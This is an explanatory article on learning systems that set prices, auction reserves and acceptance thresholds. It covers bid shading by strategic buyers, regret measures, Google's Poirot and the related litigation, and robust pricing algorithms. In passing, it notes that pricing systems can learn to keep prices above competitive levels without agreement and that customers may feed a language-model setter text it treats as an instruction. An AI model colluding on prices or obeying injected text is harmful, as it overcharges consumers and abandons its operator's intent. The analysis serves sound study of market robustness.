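# AI systems that set prices or acceptance thresholds in adversarial markets, and the safeguards they need

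## What these systems decide and how counterparties respond

Automated pricing and acceptance systems learn from market data to set commercial terms: a price, the minimum bid in an auction, or the score an applicant needs. A *setter* is any such system, and a *counterparty* is the buyer, seller, bidder, trader or applicant who faces its terms. The market is adversarial in the fairly mild sense that counterparties, who need not be malicious, gain when the terms move in their favor, and many can work out what makes the terms move.

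A *posted price* is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, like the fare on an airline's website. A *reserve price* is the lowest price at which an auctioned item will sell, like the minimum a seller sets for a used bicycle in an online auction. An *acceptance threshold* is a cut-off at or above which the setter says yes, as when a lender approves every applicant whose credit score reaches 660. These categories can overlap. If only one bidder turns up to an auction, for example, the reserve is in effect a posted price.

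AI systems that set prices or acceptance thresholds are in ordinary commercial use in 2026. Google's *Optimize floor prices in pricing rules (Beta)* describes a feature of Ad Manager, its service for publishers selling advertising space, in which a machine-learning model picks auction reserves ("floor prices") to maximise long-term revenue. Google's *Target CPM* describes another option, which moves the floor above or below the publisher's target for each bid request. In retail, AI tools help businesses decide what to charge by predicting how customers might respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer apprehension grows as retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026). Not every electronic price tag has a learning system behind it. Walmart says its digital labels do not raise prices by weather, time of day or individual shopper. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for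 Economics* (2026) collects older cases, including a system that set real prices for thousands of products on the Chinese marketplace Tmall from July 2018, and a 2015 pilot in which software chose the average room discount at five Shanghai hotels.

### The learning loop

In all of these systems, the setter chooses a price or acceptance threshold, the counterparty responds, and the setter uses that response to update its next choice. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) describes the first two steps on an advertising exchange. When someone opens a web page, the exchange sends a description of the page and the visitor, together with a reserve price, to servers that bid for advertisers. The highest bid wins if it clears the reserve. The seller's software can then record the outcome, re-estimate what advertisers will pay, and choose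 the next reserve. One advertiser may want thousands of ad slots a day, so it faces the same setter repeatedly.

A price setter's past choices limit what it can learn from its data. If a buyer refuses a price of 1.00, the setter learns that the buyer's value is below 1.00, but not whether it is 0.99 or 0.10. In *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids*, Marla, Xu and Zhou (2026) construct two populations of bidders who would leave identical records under a past reserve of 1, although their revenue-maximising reserves are 2/3 and 1/2. More bids at the old reserve would never distinguish the two populations. In their tests on eBay data, reusing the old opening bid lost up to 54% of the best attainable revenue. A live setter can get around this problem with *exploration prices*, which it picks at random to gather data rather than to maximise revenue in that round, but these cost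 money and real customers face them.

The other property is that counterparties produce the data the system uses. A bidder who knows that today's bid helps set tomorrow's reserve price has a reason to consider that effect when bidding.

### Auction formats and the best reserve

The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid in a *first-price auction*, or the second-highest bid in a *second-price auction*.

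Suppose a bidder values an item at 80 in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding 90 instead of 80 changes the result only if the best rival bid falls between the two, and then the bidder wins at a loss. Bidding 70 makes a difference only if the best rival bid is between 70 and 80, in which case the bidder misses a profitable purchase. So a bid of 80 does at least as well as any other, whatever the rivals do. Economists call a rule *incentive compatible* when no counterparty gains by misreporting, and they call a counterparty *truthful* if it acts on its real value and ignores the effect on later terms.

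In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so a bidder who bids an item's full value to them gains nothing by winning. Bidders therefore bid less than their value, a practice called *bid shading*, and how much less they should bid depends on the competition. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) works out the case where every bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each bidder should bid half their value when there are two bidders, and nine-tenths of it when there are ten. Most of the largest advertising platforms ran second-price auctions until recently, but first-price auctions have become more common. Bidders in first-price auctions shade their bids in this way even if the seller learns nothing from them. The shading that causes problems for a setter is meant to lower *later* prices, and it can occur in both first-price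 and second-price auctions.

A reserve rules out any bid below it. In a second-price auction, the winner then pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is larger. In 1990, the New Zealand government sold radio spectrum in second-price auctions without reserves. It expected about 250 million New Zealand dollars but received about 36 million, because on many licences the second bid was far below the first and there was no reserve to raise the price.

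To find the best reserve for a single bidder, write F(r) for the probability that the bidder's value is below r. The item sells with probability 1 − F(r), so the expected revenue is

r × (1 − F(r)).

For a value uniform between 0 and 1, F(r) = r, so expected revenue is r − r². The slope, 1 − 2r, is zero at r = 0.50, where expected revenue is 0.25. A reserve of 0.40 sells more often and a reserve of 0.60 brings in more per sale, but each yields 0.24. With no reserve, a lone bidder in a second-price auction pays nothing. Amin and colleagues note that a nontrivial fraction of auctions on advertising exchanges have only one bidder.

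If there is a second bidder whose value is drawn from the same uniform distribution, a seller with no reserve receives the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. The calculation for a reserve of 0.50 follows.

| The two values | Probability | Average payment | Contribution to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.50 | 1/4 | 0 (no sale) | 0 |
| One above, one below | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both above 0.50 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

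The total is 5/12, a quarter more than 1/3. For a general reserve r, the total is 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³, whose slope is 2r(1 − 2r), so the best reserve is again 0.50. Nedelec and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of value distributions, the best reserve for a bidder is the same with or without competitors.

This improvement leaves the bidders worse off. Each bidder's expected gain falls from 1/6 to 1/12, and the item goes unsold a quarter of the time. Together the bidders lose 1/6 while the seller gains 1/12, so the bidders have more at stake in the level of the reserve than the seller does.

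Bidders can also move the reserve, because the setter needs F to calculate it and has to estimate F from bids. Suppose the lone bidder halves every bid. The recorded "values" now run from 0 to 0.50, and the same formula, correctly applied, gives a best reserve of 0.25.

### Regret, and what a no-regret learner promises

Engineers usually judge a learning rule by its *regret*, the revenue it lost compared with the single price that would have earned the most over all T rounds, given how counterparties actually behaved. A learner is *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, it earns about as much per round as someone who saw the whole record in advance but had to pick one price for all of it.

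With ordinary customers, this is a strong guarantee. Rawat reports the standard result that, when customers each buy once and their values come from a fixed but unknown distribution, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as the square root of the number of customers. Over 10,000 customers, that is roughly 100 customers' worth of revenue, though the exact figure depends on constants that the formula leaves out. Some loss is unavoidable because the setter learns more from prices far from the best one, but those prices also lose more revenue.

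The guarantee is weak because it measures regret against how buyers actually behaved. Amin and colleagues consider a single buyer who returns every round and refuses any price above some small amount. Suppose the item is worth 0.80 to the buyer in each of 10,000 rounds, but the buyer accepts nothing above 0.10. A no-regret learner will settle near 0.10 and collect about 1,000. The best fixed price against this behavior is also 0.10, so regret is close to zero and the guarantee holds. A truthful buyer would have paid nearly 8,000, but regret doesn't count the missing 7,000, and a learner with lower regret reaches the bad price sooner. Amin and colleagues therefore prefer *strategic regret*, which compares the learner's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from truthful buyers.

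Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, had already found this fault in a more general form. Ordinary regret compares the learner with an imaginary player who makes different choices while the opponent keeps reacting to the learner's original ones, which could never happen in practice. In a pricing version of their extreme example, a buyer leaves for good if they dislike the opening price. Every later price then earns nothing, so no alternative looks better in the record and measured regret is about zero. Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which compares the setter's earnings with what it would have earned by playing another price from the start, with the opponent reacting to that price. They also prove that no learner can keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against every opponent with unlimited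 memory.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still treats policy regret as the natural benchmark for opponents who adapt. For pricing, however, it has a gap that Amin and colleagues identified in 2013. The stubborn buyer in the example refuses prices above 0.10 whatever the setter does, so policy regret equals ordinary regret and fails to count the same 7,000. Anyone who approves a setter because it is labeled "no-regret" should therefore ask which kind of regret the label refers to.

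### How counterparties work the loop

A returning bidder can bid below their true value now so that the reserve price falls later. An applicant or shopper can change the data a setter reads about a person or item without changing what the data is meant to measure, which is called *feature manipulation*. A trader with better information can accept a dealer's quote only when it is wrong, which exposes the dealer to *adverse selection*, the tendency of offers to attract mostly those who know the terms are too good. A trader can also send small orders to see how a quote responds, push it in a useful direction, and then place a large order. If the system reads language, a customer can try to influence its decision with an invented rival offer or with text that the model treats as an instruction.

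How much strategic bidding a price setter faces depends a good deal on who the bidders are. Nedelec and colleagues contrast eBay, where an individual buyer takes part in a few auctions at most, with advertising exchanges, where a handful of companies bid on behalf of many advertisers and meet the same seller billions of times a day. An eBay buyer has little reason to give up a purchase to lower next month's reserve price, but an advertising intermediary has a strong reason to do so. Google evidently expects this behaviour, since it says its model for optimised floor prices adjusts for how bidders behave over the long term.

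One-time customers can also harm the seller. Rawat describes a model by Liu and colleagues in which each buyer sees the pricing rule and can, at some cost, distort the features that the seller uses to predict willingness to pay. Any seller who takes the reported features at face value keeps losing revenue, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of customers. More data does not help, because the new data are distorted in the same way.

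Buyer-side software makes all of these tactics easier to attempt. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, notes that bidders increasingly use automated agents that learn by no-regret methods. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss agents that bargain for people and cite experiments in which some agents got much better deals than others.

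### Harm to the counterparty

Sellers can also exploit these same bidding agents. Zhao recounts 2018 work by Braverman and colleagues showing that when bidders use common no-regret rules, a seller who knows the rule can take a bidder's entire gain by varying the auction format over time. In repeated first-price auctions, the seller can earn more than the best possible one-off auction would yield just by adjusting the reserve price. It is hard for a seller to know a stranger's bidding algorithm, but easier for a platform that also supplies the bidding software.

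People can end up worse off without any such design. CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* covers an investigation by two consumer groups, Groundwork Collaborative and Consumer Reports, into price tests on the grocery platform Instacart. The software showed shoppers different prices for the same goods in the same store and recorded who bought and who didn't. Identical baskets cost some shoppers up to 23% more. Instacart disputed the groups' estimate of the yearly cost to a family and said that it did not use personal data to set prices. In December 2025 it announced that it would stop letting retailers use AI to charge customers different prices for identical items on its platform. If Instacart's account is right, shoppers paid unequal prices merely because the system was gathering data. Hadfield and Koh note that competing price-setting systems can also learn to keep prices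 above the competitive level without any agreement.

Safe limits on a setter must therefore guard against both prices that counterparties have talked or traded down and prices that the setter has pushed up at their expense. Google's *Optimize pricing to reflect inventory's value* describes modest limits of both kinds for a tool that raises auction floors. The tool never sets a floor below the publisher's own, and any change applies equally to all bidders.

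## Estimating what a buyer gains by shading bids

An analyst can estimate what a buyer could gain from a setter by working through the same sales twice, first with a truthful buyer and then with one that knows how the setter learns and acts to maximize its *surplus* (the value of what it buys minus what it pays) over the whole period. The difference in surplus between the two runs is the buyer's incentive to shade. The seller loses the difference in revenue, which can be far larger than the buyer's gain.

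### A lone bidder who halves every bid

The lone bidder in the earlier example has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the best reserve is 0.50 and revenue averages 0.25 per auction. If the bidder is truthful, it buys in half the auctions. Its value averages 0.75 when it buys, so its surplus averages 0.25 per purchase, or 0.125 per auction.

If the bidder halves every bid, the learned reserve falls to 0.25. The bidder still clears the reserve exactly when its value is above 0.50, so it buys the same items as before at half the price. Its surplus doubles to 0.25 per auction, and the seller's revenue halves to 0.125.

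Halving is an arbitrary choice, and the bidder gains more by cutting bids further. If the bidder multiplies every bid by c, the reserve becomes c/2, revenue becomes c/4 and the bidder's surplus becomes 0.375 − c/4. At c = 0.10 the seller earns 0.025, and revenue approaches zero as c does. A seller facing a lone bidder therefore needs a minimum price that doesn't depend on the bids.

A rival limits the damage, because a low bid can now lose. Suppose one truthful rival has the same spread of values, each bidder faces a reserve learned from its own bids, and the item goes unsold if the highest bidder misses its reserve. The shading bidder's surplus per auction is then

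(7c − 5c²) / 24.

A truthful bidder (c = 1) gets a surplus of 0.083, and one who halves every bid gets 0.094, a gain of only 12.5%. The best uniform cut is 30%, which raises surplus to 0.102, 22.5% more than truthful bidding.

These figures apply after the reserve has adjusted. While the reserve is still 0.50, a lone bidder who halves its bids wins nothing and gives up a surplus of 0.125 per auction. Once the reserve drops to 0.25, the bidder gains 0.125 per auction over truthful bidding. If the seller re-estimates the reserve once a day from that day's bids, the bidder loses one day's surplus and recovers it by the end of the next day.

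### A buyer who misleads a price experiment

Many setters gather data first and then act on it. Suppose a seller tries prices of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 for 25 rounds each, in that order, and then spends another 900 rounds charging whichever price earned the most. The same buyer appears in every round and always values the item at 0.85. A truthful buyer would accept every offer, but a strategic one might accept only 0.20 so that the higher prices appear to earn nothing.

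| | Accepts every price | Accepts only 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the 100 trial rounds | 50 | 5 |
| Revenue in the next 900 rounds | 720 | 180 |
| Total revenue | 770 | 185 |
| Buyer's surplus | 80 | 601 |
| Ordinary regret | 30 | 15 |
| Strategic regret | 30 | 615 |

The benchmark for ordinary regret here is 200, the most that any fixed price earns from a buyer who accepts only 0.20. The benchmark for strategic regret is 800, which a price of 0.80 earns from a truthful buyer. When the buyer cheats, ordinary regret falls from 30 to 15, so the seller appears to do better by that measure even though its revenue falls by three-quarters.

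### Impatient buyers and smaller lies

A buyer who shades bids gives up good purchases early in exchange for cheap ones later, so shading is profitable only if the buyer values later gains enough. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. A gain 100 rounds away is worth 37% as much as the same gain now at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.6% as much at 0.95.

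With a discount factor of 0.99, a buyer who refuses every price above 0.20 loses about 11.7 in missed purchases and gains 22.0 later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the buyer loses 2.1 and gains 0.07, but this is not enough to conclude that a seller facing the less patient buyer is safe.

That conclusion is wrong, because the buyer can mislead the seller at a lower cost. The trial at 0.60 earns the seller 15 if the buyer accepts all 25 offers. To make 0.80 look worse, the buyer only has to keep the seller's revenue at 0.80 below 15, which it can do by accepting the first 18 of the 25 offers and refusing the last seven. Each refusal costs the buyer only the 0.05 it would have kept on the purchase. The table gives the fewest refusals needed to steer the seller to each lower price, with the refusals made as late as possible.

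| Final price | Refusals needed | Cost and gain at 0.99 | Cost and gain at 0.95 | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7 | 0.13 and 7.3 | 0.003 and 0.024 | 584 |
| 0.40 | 22 | 1.4 and 14.6 | 0.07 and 0.05 | 394 |
| 0.20 | 49 | 6.4 and 22.0 | 0.81 and 0.07 | 199 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, all three lies increase the buyer's surplus, and the largest increases it most. At 0.95, only the smallest lie helps. The buyer gains about 0.02 on a total discounted surplus of about 11.5, while the seller loses 186 of its 770 in revenue. The buyer gains from this lie at any discount factor above roughly 0.79, so even a buyer who looks barely five rounds ahead has a reason to use it.

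Much of the incentive to shade comes from the order in which the seller tests prices. It tests the highest price last, so the buyer lies just before it collects the reward. If the seller had tested 0.80 first, the same seven refusals would cost the buyer 0.12 at a discount factor of 0.95, for the same gain of 0.02. An estimate of the incentive to shade therefore has to search over lies of every size and timing, because checking only the largest lie would have cleared this price setter for use.

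### The buyer's horizon and the loss no seller can avoid

Amin and colleagues analyse a pricing rule that repeats the trial-then-charge cycle in ever longer phases. In their model, the seller announces its learning rule in advance, and the buyer then picks the strategy that maximises its own discounted surplus. This assumption is pessimistic because real buyers rarely get to read the seller's code, though they can learn a good deal by experiment.

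If p* is the price that earns the most from a truthful buyer, strategic regret over T rounds is

T × p* × (probability that the buyer's value is at least p*) − the seller's expected revenue.

The minimum strategic regret depends on the buyer's *effective horizon*, which Amin and colleagues define as the sum of the discount weights over all rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.95 has a horizon of 20 rounds. At 0.99 the horizon is 100, and with no discounting it is 1,000. They prove that for every pricing rule there is some buyer against whom strategic regret is at least one-twelfth of the horizon. The seller's average loss per round can therefore approach zero only if the buyer's horizon grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

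Every rule fails against a buyer who does not discount, as an example with two possible buyers shows. One values the item at 0.50 in every round and the other at 1.00. Suppose a rule loses at most L against the first buyer over T rounds. That buyer then pays at least 0.50T − L in total. Since it never pays more in total than the goods are worth to it, it must buy in at least T − 2L rounds, at an average price of no more than 0.50. The seller sees only acceptances and refusals, so if the second buyer copies the first, the seller offers it the same prices. The second buyer can therefore keep at least 0.50 per purchase on average, or 0.50T − L in total, and the seller loses at least that much. Reducing L raises this second loss, so any rule must lose at least 0.25T against one of the two buyers.

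Amin and colleagues point out that a seller who posts prices entirely at random gets honest answers, because no answer affects a later price, and so soon has a good estimate of the buyer's values. The difficulty is in using that estimate, because once the seller sets prices from it, the buyer has a reason to distort it.

A badly designed rule can lose far more than the lower bound. At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is below 2, but the seven well-timed refusals leave the trial-then-charge seller with strategic regret of 216. Better learning rules can close much of that gap.

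An analyst still has to choose a discount factor, and a value as low as 0.95 can mislead because the factor applies per round, and in advertising a round lasts a fraction of a second. An advertiser that meets the same seller 1,000 times a day and values a gain a month from now at half of one today has a discount factor of about 0.99998 and a horizon of about 43,000 rounds. Amin and colleagues justify discounting by noting that some ad slots lose value quickly, for example once the advertised film has opened. This reasoning fits a short campaign better than a retailer that advertises all year, because tomorrow's visitors are worth as much to the retailer as today's. For a buyer that bids often over a long period, it is prudent to assume almost no discounting.

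### Shading strategies that software can learn

Cutting every bid by the same proportion is a crude strategy. Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019), in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, trained a neural network to find better ones. They assume the seller sees the bidder's full distribution of bids and sets the reserve price that maximizes revenue from it. The bidder chooses a rule for turning values into bids, knowing that this rule also determines the reserve price.

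Their main tool is the *virtual value* of a bid b:

b − (1 − F(b)) / f(b),

where F(b) is the share of bids below b and f(b) is the density of bids at b. Roughly, it is the extra revenue the seller gets by lowering the reserve far enough to admit bids at b. The seller wants to admit bids with a positive virtual value and exclude those with a negative one, so the reserve sits where the virtual value crosses zero. A bidder who reshapes its low bids so that their virtual value is exactly zero leaves the seller indifferent about admitting them. Nedelec and colleagues call this *thresholding*.

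Under thresholding, the lone bidder with a uniform value bids truthfully above 0.50 and bids 0.25 / (1 − v) for any lower value v. It bids 0.25 when its value is 0, and 0.33 when its value is 0.25. The seller now earns 0.25 per auction from any reserve between 0.25 and 0.50. If the seller picks 0.25, the bidder wins every auction and pays 0.25 each time for something worth 0.50 on average. The bidder's surplus doubles from 0.125 to 0.25, as it did with halved bids, but this time the seller's revenue doesn't fall. The bidder overpays when its value is below 0.25, but its gains on other purchases more than make up for those losses.

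A check for unusually low bids would miss this manipulation, because the bidder has raised its low bids. The strategy depends on the seller choosing the lowest of several equally good reserves, but Nedelec and colleagues note that the bidder can make the lowest one strictly better for the seller with an arbitrarily small change to its bids. With one truthful rival, the same formula raises the bidder's surplus from 0.083 to 0.132 while its total payments stay the same.

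The best strategy is awkward to compute because the reserve can jump. In one example from Nedelec and colleagues, a tiny change in the bidding rule moves the reserve from 0.18 to 0.58, in terms of the bidder's value, and cuts the bidder's surplus from 0.14 to 0.09. To get around this, they treat a bid as admitted whenever its virtual value is positive, and they smooth that yes-or-no test so that small changes in the strategy's neural network produce small changes in the score. They prove that a strategy that is best under the unsmoothed test earns the same surplus against the real reserve. The network has one layer of 200 units, which is tiny by current standards.

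They tested it in simulation on four auction rules:

- In the *lazy* second-price auction, the highest bidder wins only if it clears its own reserve.
- The *eager* version first removes every bidder below its reserve and then runs a second-price auction among the rest.
- The *boosted* auction also multiplies each bid by a factor learned from that bidder's past bids.
- The *Myerson* auction, named after the economist Roger Myerson, gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and earns the most possible from truthful bidders.

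The gains below are the network's surplus relative to that of a truthful bidder facing revenue-maximising reserves. When values are exponentially distributed, low values are common and very high ones are rare.

| Auction rule | Uniform values, one rival | Uniform values, three rivals | Exponential values, one rival | Exponential values, three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy second-price | +72% | +20% | +50% | +14% |
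| Eager second-price | +51% | +25% | +73% | +19% |
| Boosted second-price | +200% | +37.5% | +60% | +52% |
| Myerson | +195% | +97.5% | +113% | +67% |

Strategic bidders tend to gain the most under the rules that use the most information from past bids. In the Myerson auction with exponential values and one rival, the strategic bidder did better than it would have with no reserves (0.64 against 0.50), because the rival's reserve removed some of the competition.

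These gains are probably near the top of the realistic range, because the rivals all bid truthfully, the bidder knew how their bids were distributed, and the seller adjusted to the new bids at once. The gains also shrink as rivals join. Nedelec and colleagues cite earlier work that found a median of six participants in online advertising auctions, more than in any of their tests. Still, the bidder has the most to gain in auctions with one or two serious bidders, where a reserve has the most effect.

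### Shading in real advertising markets

There is little direct field evidence that bidders shade their bids to lower a later reserve price. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, which found that strategic bidding in search advertising reduced revenue. Internal Google documents that became exhibits in the US government's antitrust case describe a related practice in much more detail.

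Project Poirot was a Google system that automatically lowered the bids of advertisers who had set a fixed bid per thousand ad views. It ran inside DoubleClick Bid Manager, a Google tool for buying ad slots on many exchanges, including Google's AdX. According to *Poirot v2.0* (Bangla, 2018), an internal launch paper, Google ran background experiments that cut bids by different amounts, fitted a curve of advertiser surplus for each exchange and range of bids, and then used the multiplier that gave the highest surplus on the curve. The first version could cut a bid to 60% of its original level, and the second to 10%.

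The results show that software can infer how an exchange sets prices without being given that information. On AppNexus, then the largest outside exchange for this tool, Poirot cut bids to 38% of their original level in auctions labeled first-price. Advertiser surplus there rose by 31.4% and spending fell by 38.4%. In AppNexus auctions labeled second-price, Poirot left bids unchanged, as theory recommends when the label is accurate. Across all outside exchanges, surplus on the affected bids rose by 13.6% in a nine-day experiment on 1% of traffic. However, on PubMatic, another exchange, the same version cut spending but also reduced advertiser surplus by 7.8%.

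Those surplus figures rest on the assumption that an advertiser's original bid equals its true value. The affected bids won 21.2% fewer auctions on outside exchanges. If advertisers valued the lost slots at more than they had bid, the experiment overstated their gain.

The exchanges responded too. Bangla reports that the first launch had twice the impact of the second in tests, but that exchanges then kept revenue from dropping by changing their pricing, for instance with *soft floors*. If the winning bid is below the soft floor, the bidder pays its own bid instead of the second-highest. In *Poirot to launch 6/19*, an email written a month after the first launch, Jayaram (2017) instead attributed flat total spending to advertisers' budgets moving elsewhere. Spending through the tool fell by about 10% on outside exchanges and rose by about 9% on AdX. Under either explanation, a forecast that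 held the other side's behavior fixed would have been wrong.

Poirot chose the bid that was most profitable under the pricing it observed, rather than trying to lower future reserves. Its experiments were also badly suited to detecting whether shading could lower them. If an exchange learns its reserves from all of an advertiser's bids, shading 1% of them will hardly change the reserve, so the experiment will measure the cost of shading without the benefit. A small randomised trial can therefore show no gain from shading even where shading every bid would be very profitable.

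### Reserve optimisation and the Google litigation

Google also adjusted prices on the selling side, under the name *reserve price optimisation*. A slide in the Department of Justice's *Government Plaintiffs' Rebuttal* (2025) places this step in the final auction logic of Google's ad server, the software that decides which ad a publisher shows. The slide was part of a closing argument. Its price floors of $0.90 and $1.00 are illustrative, and it does not show how far real floors moved.

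Google's rivals allege that the two systems worked together to Google's advantage. OpenX (2025), an exchange suing Google for damages, alleges that Poirot did not target AdX even though AdX optimised its reserves. PubMatic's *Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that Google used Poirot to thwart *header bidding*, a technique that lets publishers collect bids from several exchanges at once. Bangla's paper does report that the second version of Poirot had no effect on AdX, and it projected that Google's net revenue would rise by $41 million a year as budgets shifted. One side's estimate, from expert slides for the Department of Justice, puts the yearly loss of advertising spending at $59.5 million for the first version and $267.9 million for the second.

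In Google's own documents, Poirot has another purpose. Bangla describes it as protection for advertisers against exchanges that departed from second-price rules, and Jayaram reports that advertisers' surplus on the affected exchanges rose by 12%. In its answer to the complaint, Google (2024) said the government had taken a one-sided view of a complicated market and was treating success as misconduct. The two accounts of Poirot are partly compatible, because a tool can save advertisers money on rival exchanges and also steer their budgets to its owner's exchange.

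The court's findings are narrower than the allegations. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema held that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its products in those markets together. She rejected a claim about advertiser ad networks. The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that her remedies opinion, unsealed on September 16, 2026, bans several practices by name for the sales it covers, including Unified Pricing Rules, which had stopped publishers from setting different floors for different exchanges. The article does not list Poirot or reserve price optimisation among the banned practices.

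Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX or publish its auction code. Google must instead give publishers a data file for each ad served, with the candidate prices, any adjustments and the reason the winner was chosen. Publishers will also be able to get AdX bid data that includes losing bids. With these records, a publisher could check how a floor moved and how bids changed afterwards, which outsiders have mostly had to infer. The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome substantial relief. Google welcomed the refusal to break up its tools in a statement quoted in Marketing Brew's *Google won't have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case*. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that Google disputes the finding of liability and plans to appeal.

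The remedies are to last six years, starting 60 days after the court enters its final judgment. *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in early October the two sides still disagreed about how long Google should have to make the changes and who should monitor them. In mid-November, Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* described them as still working through the final judgment. Private claims continue in New York, where a judge ruled in October 2025 that Google cannot reargue its liability for the two monopolies (PPC Land, *Court clears path for private damages in Google ad tech cases*). Google intends to ask that court to postpone a trial scheduled for April while it appeals (Perlman, 2026, *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal*).

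### Whether bidders notice a hidden reserve

In a newer case that centers on how bidders respond, the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), and 22 states sued Amazon in August 2026 over its search advertising auctions. *FTC Sues Amazon Over Alleged $20 Billion Advertising Surcharge Scheme* (Osmundson, 2026) reports the agency's claim that hidden changes to the auctions overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion. Amazon had told advertisers that a winner would pay one cent more than the second-highest bid. The suit alleges that winners paid their own full bid about 80% of the time, as CBS News' *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon over alleged secret ad surcharge scheme* reports. It also quotes an internal discussion of raising prices in the hope that advertisers would not notice the increase and so would not lower their bids.

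Amazon replies that advertisers adjust their bids to the results they get, whatever they have read about the auction, and that average winning bids for its sponsored product ads fell by 50% between 2019 and 2025. No court has ruled on these claims. We would expect a fall of that size if bidders had worked out the real rule and shaded their bids, but cheaper ad slots or weaker demand could also explain it. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst would need to compare bids in auctions with and without the hidden charge over the same period.

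## Choosing a learning rule that buyers cannot easily steer

Buyers gain from shading, or bidding below their true value, when a low bid costs them little today and lowers later prices a lot. A seller can discourage this by making each low bid more costly to the buyer or by limiting how much it affects later prices. Both methods reduce the seller's revenue somewhat, and the amount depends mainly on how patient the buyers are and whether they have rivals.

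### Longer trials

In the earlier experiment with four prices, the buyer had to refuse only seven of the 25 offers at 0.80 to bring the final price down to 0.60. The simplest fix is a longer trial, because the buyer has to refuse just over a quarter of the offers at 0.80 to make that price look worse than 0.60. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lower price is worth about 4 to the buyer when the trial ends, which outweighs the loss from at most 31 refusals. If the seller tries each price for 125 rounds, the buyer needs 32 refusals, so misleading the seller is no longer profitable. The trial then takes up half of the 1,000 rounds, but the seller earns 650 instead of 584.

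A more patient buyer can afford more refusals. At a discount factor of 0.99, the seller would need about 640 rounds per price.

The Phased algorithm of Amin and colleagues lengthens its trials as it goes:

1. Divide time into phases of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on.
2. At the start of a phase of length L, offer every price on a fixed list for L^α rounds each, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the seller picks. (If the phase is too short for that, split it equally among the prices.)
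3. For the rest of the phase, charge the price that earned the most in that trial.

The buyer has no reason to lie in step 3, because those answers don't affect any later price. In step 2, a longer trial means the buyer would have to start lying so early that it would lose more than the distant reward is worth. In a phase of about a million rounds, each price gets 1,024 trial rounds if α is 0.50 and 32,768 if α is 0.75.

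Strategic regret grows no faster than T^α + H^(1/α), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the buyer's effective horizon. The first term is the loss from the trials and the second is the loss from being misled, so a seller facing patient buyers should choose a larger α. The proof assumes that the buyer's value is drawn each round from a fixed distribution and a tiny change in price never causes a large change in sales.

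### Slow descent and penalized refusals

If the buyer's value is the same every round, the seller can start high and come down slowly. The Monotone algorithm of Amin and colleagues starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by a number β just below 1 after each refusal, and otherwise leaves it alone. One refusal buys only a tiny discount. A buyer with value v and discount factor γ keeps refusing a price p only while

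v − p < p(1 − β) × γ / (1 − γ).

The left side is the surplus from buying now, and the right side is what one more price cut is worth over all later rounds.

The choice of β matters a great deal. Amin and colleagues set it to √T / (1 + √T), which requires no knowledge of the buyer. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) uses 1 − 1/√(TH) when the seller knows the buyer's horizon. It also proves that any rule that never raises its price loses revenue on the order of √T against some buyer, even when buyers are truthful.

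Their own algorithm searches faster and penalizes refusals:

1. Start with a price range from 0 to 1 and a step of 1/2.
2. Raise the price one step at a time from the bottom of the range until the buyer refuses.
3. Keep offering the refused price until r rounds have passed.
4. Shrink the range to the gap between the last accepted price and the refused one, square the step, and go back to step 2.
5. Once the range is narrower than 1/T, charge its lower end for the remaining rounds.

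Squaring the step shrinks the range so quickly that a million rounds need at most six searches, with one refused price in each. The repetition in step 3 deters lying because the buyer must go without the item for r rounds before seeing a lower price. With r = 240 and a discount factor of 0.95, a gain after that wait is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of the same gain now. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that strategic regret is at most

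(vr + 1)(⌈log₂ log₂ T⌉ + 1) + (1 + γ)γ^r T / (2(1 − γ)(1 − γ^r)),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Raising r increases the first term, which is mostly the cost of waiting out honest refusals, and shrinks the second, which is the cost of lies.

The table applies these formulas to the buyer who values the item at 0.85. The patient buyer in the last column has a discount factor of about 0.99998, the same as the earlier advertiser who meets the seller 1,000 times a day.

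| Seller's revenue | 1,000 rounds, discount factor 0.95 | 1,000,000 rounds, discount factor 0.95 | 1,000,000 rounds, patient buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging 0.85 throughout | 850 | 850,000 | 850,000 |
| Slow descent, standard β | 526 | 833,500 | 19,100 |
| Slow descent, β tuned to the buyer's horizon | 717 | 845,700 | 652,000 |
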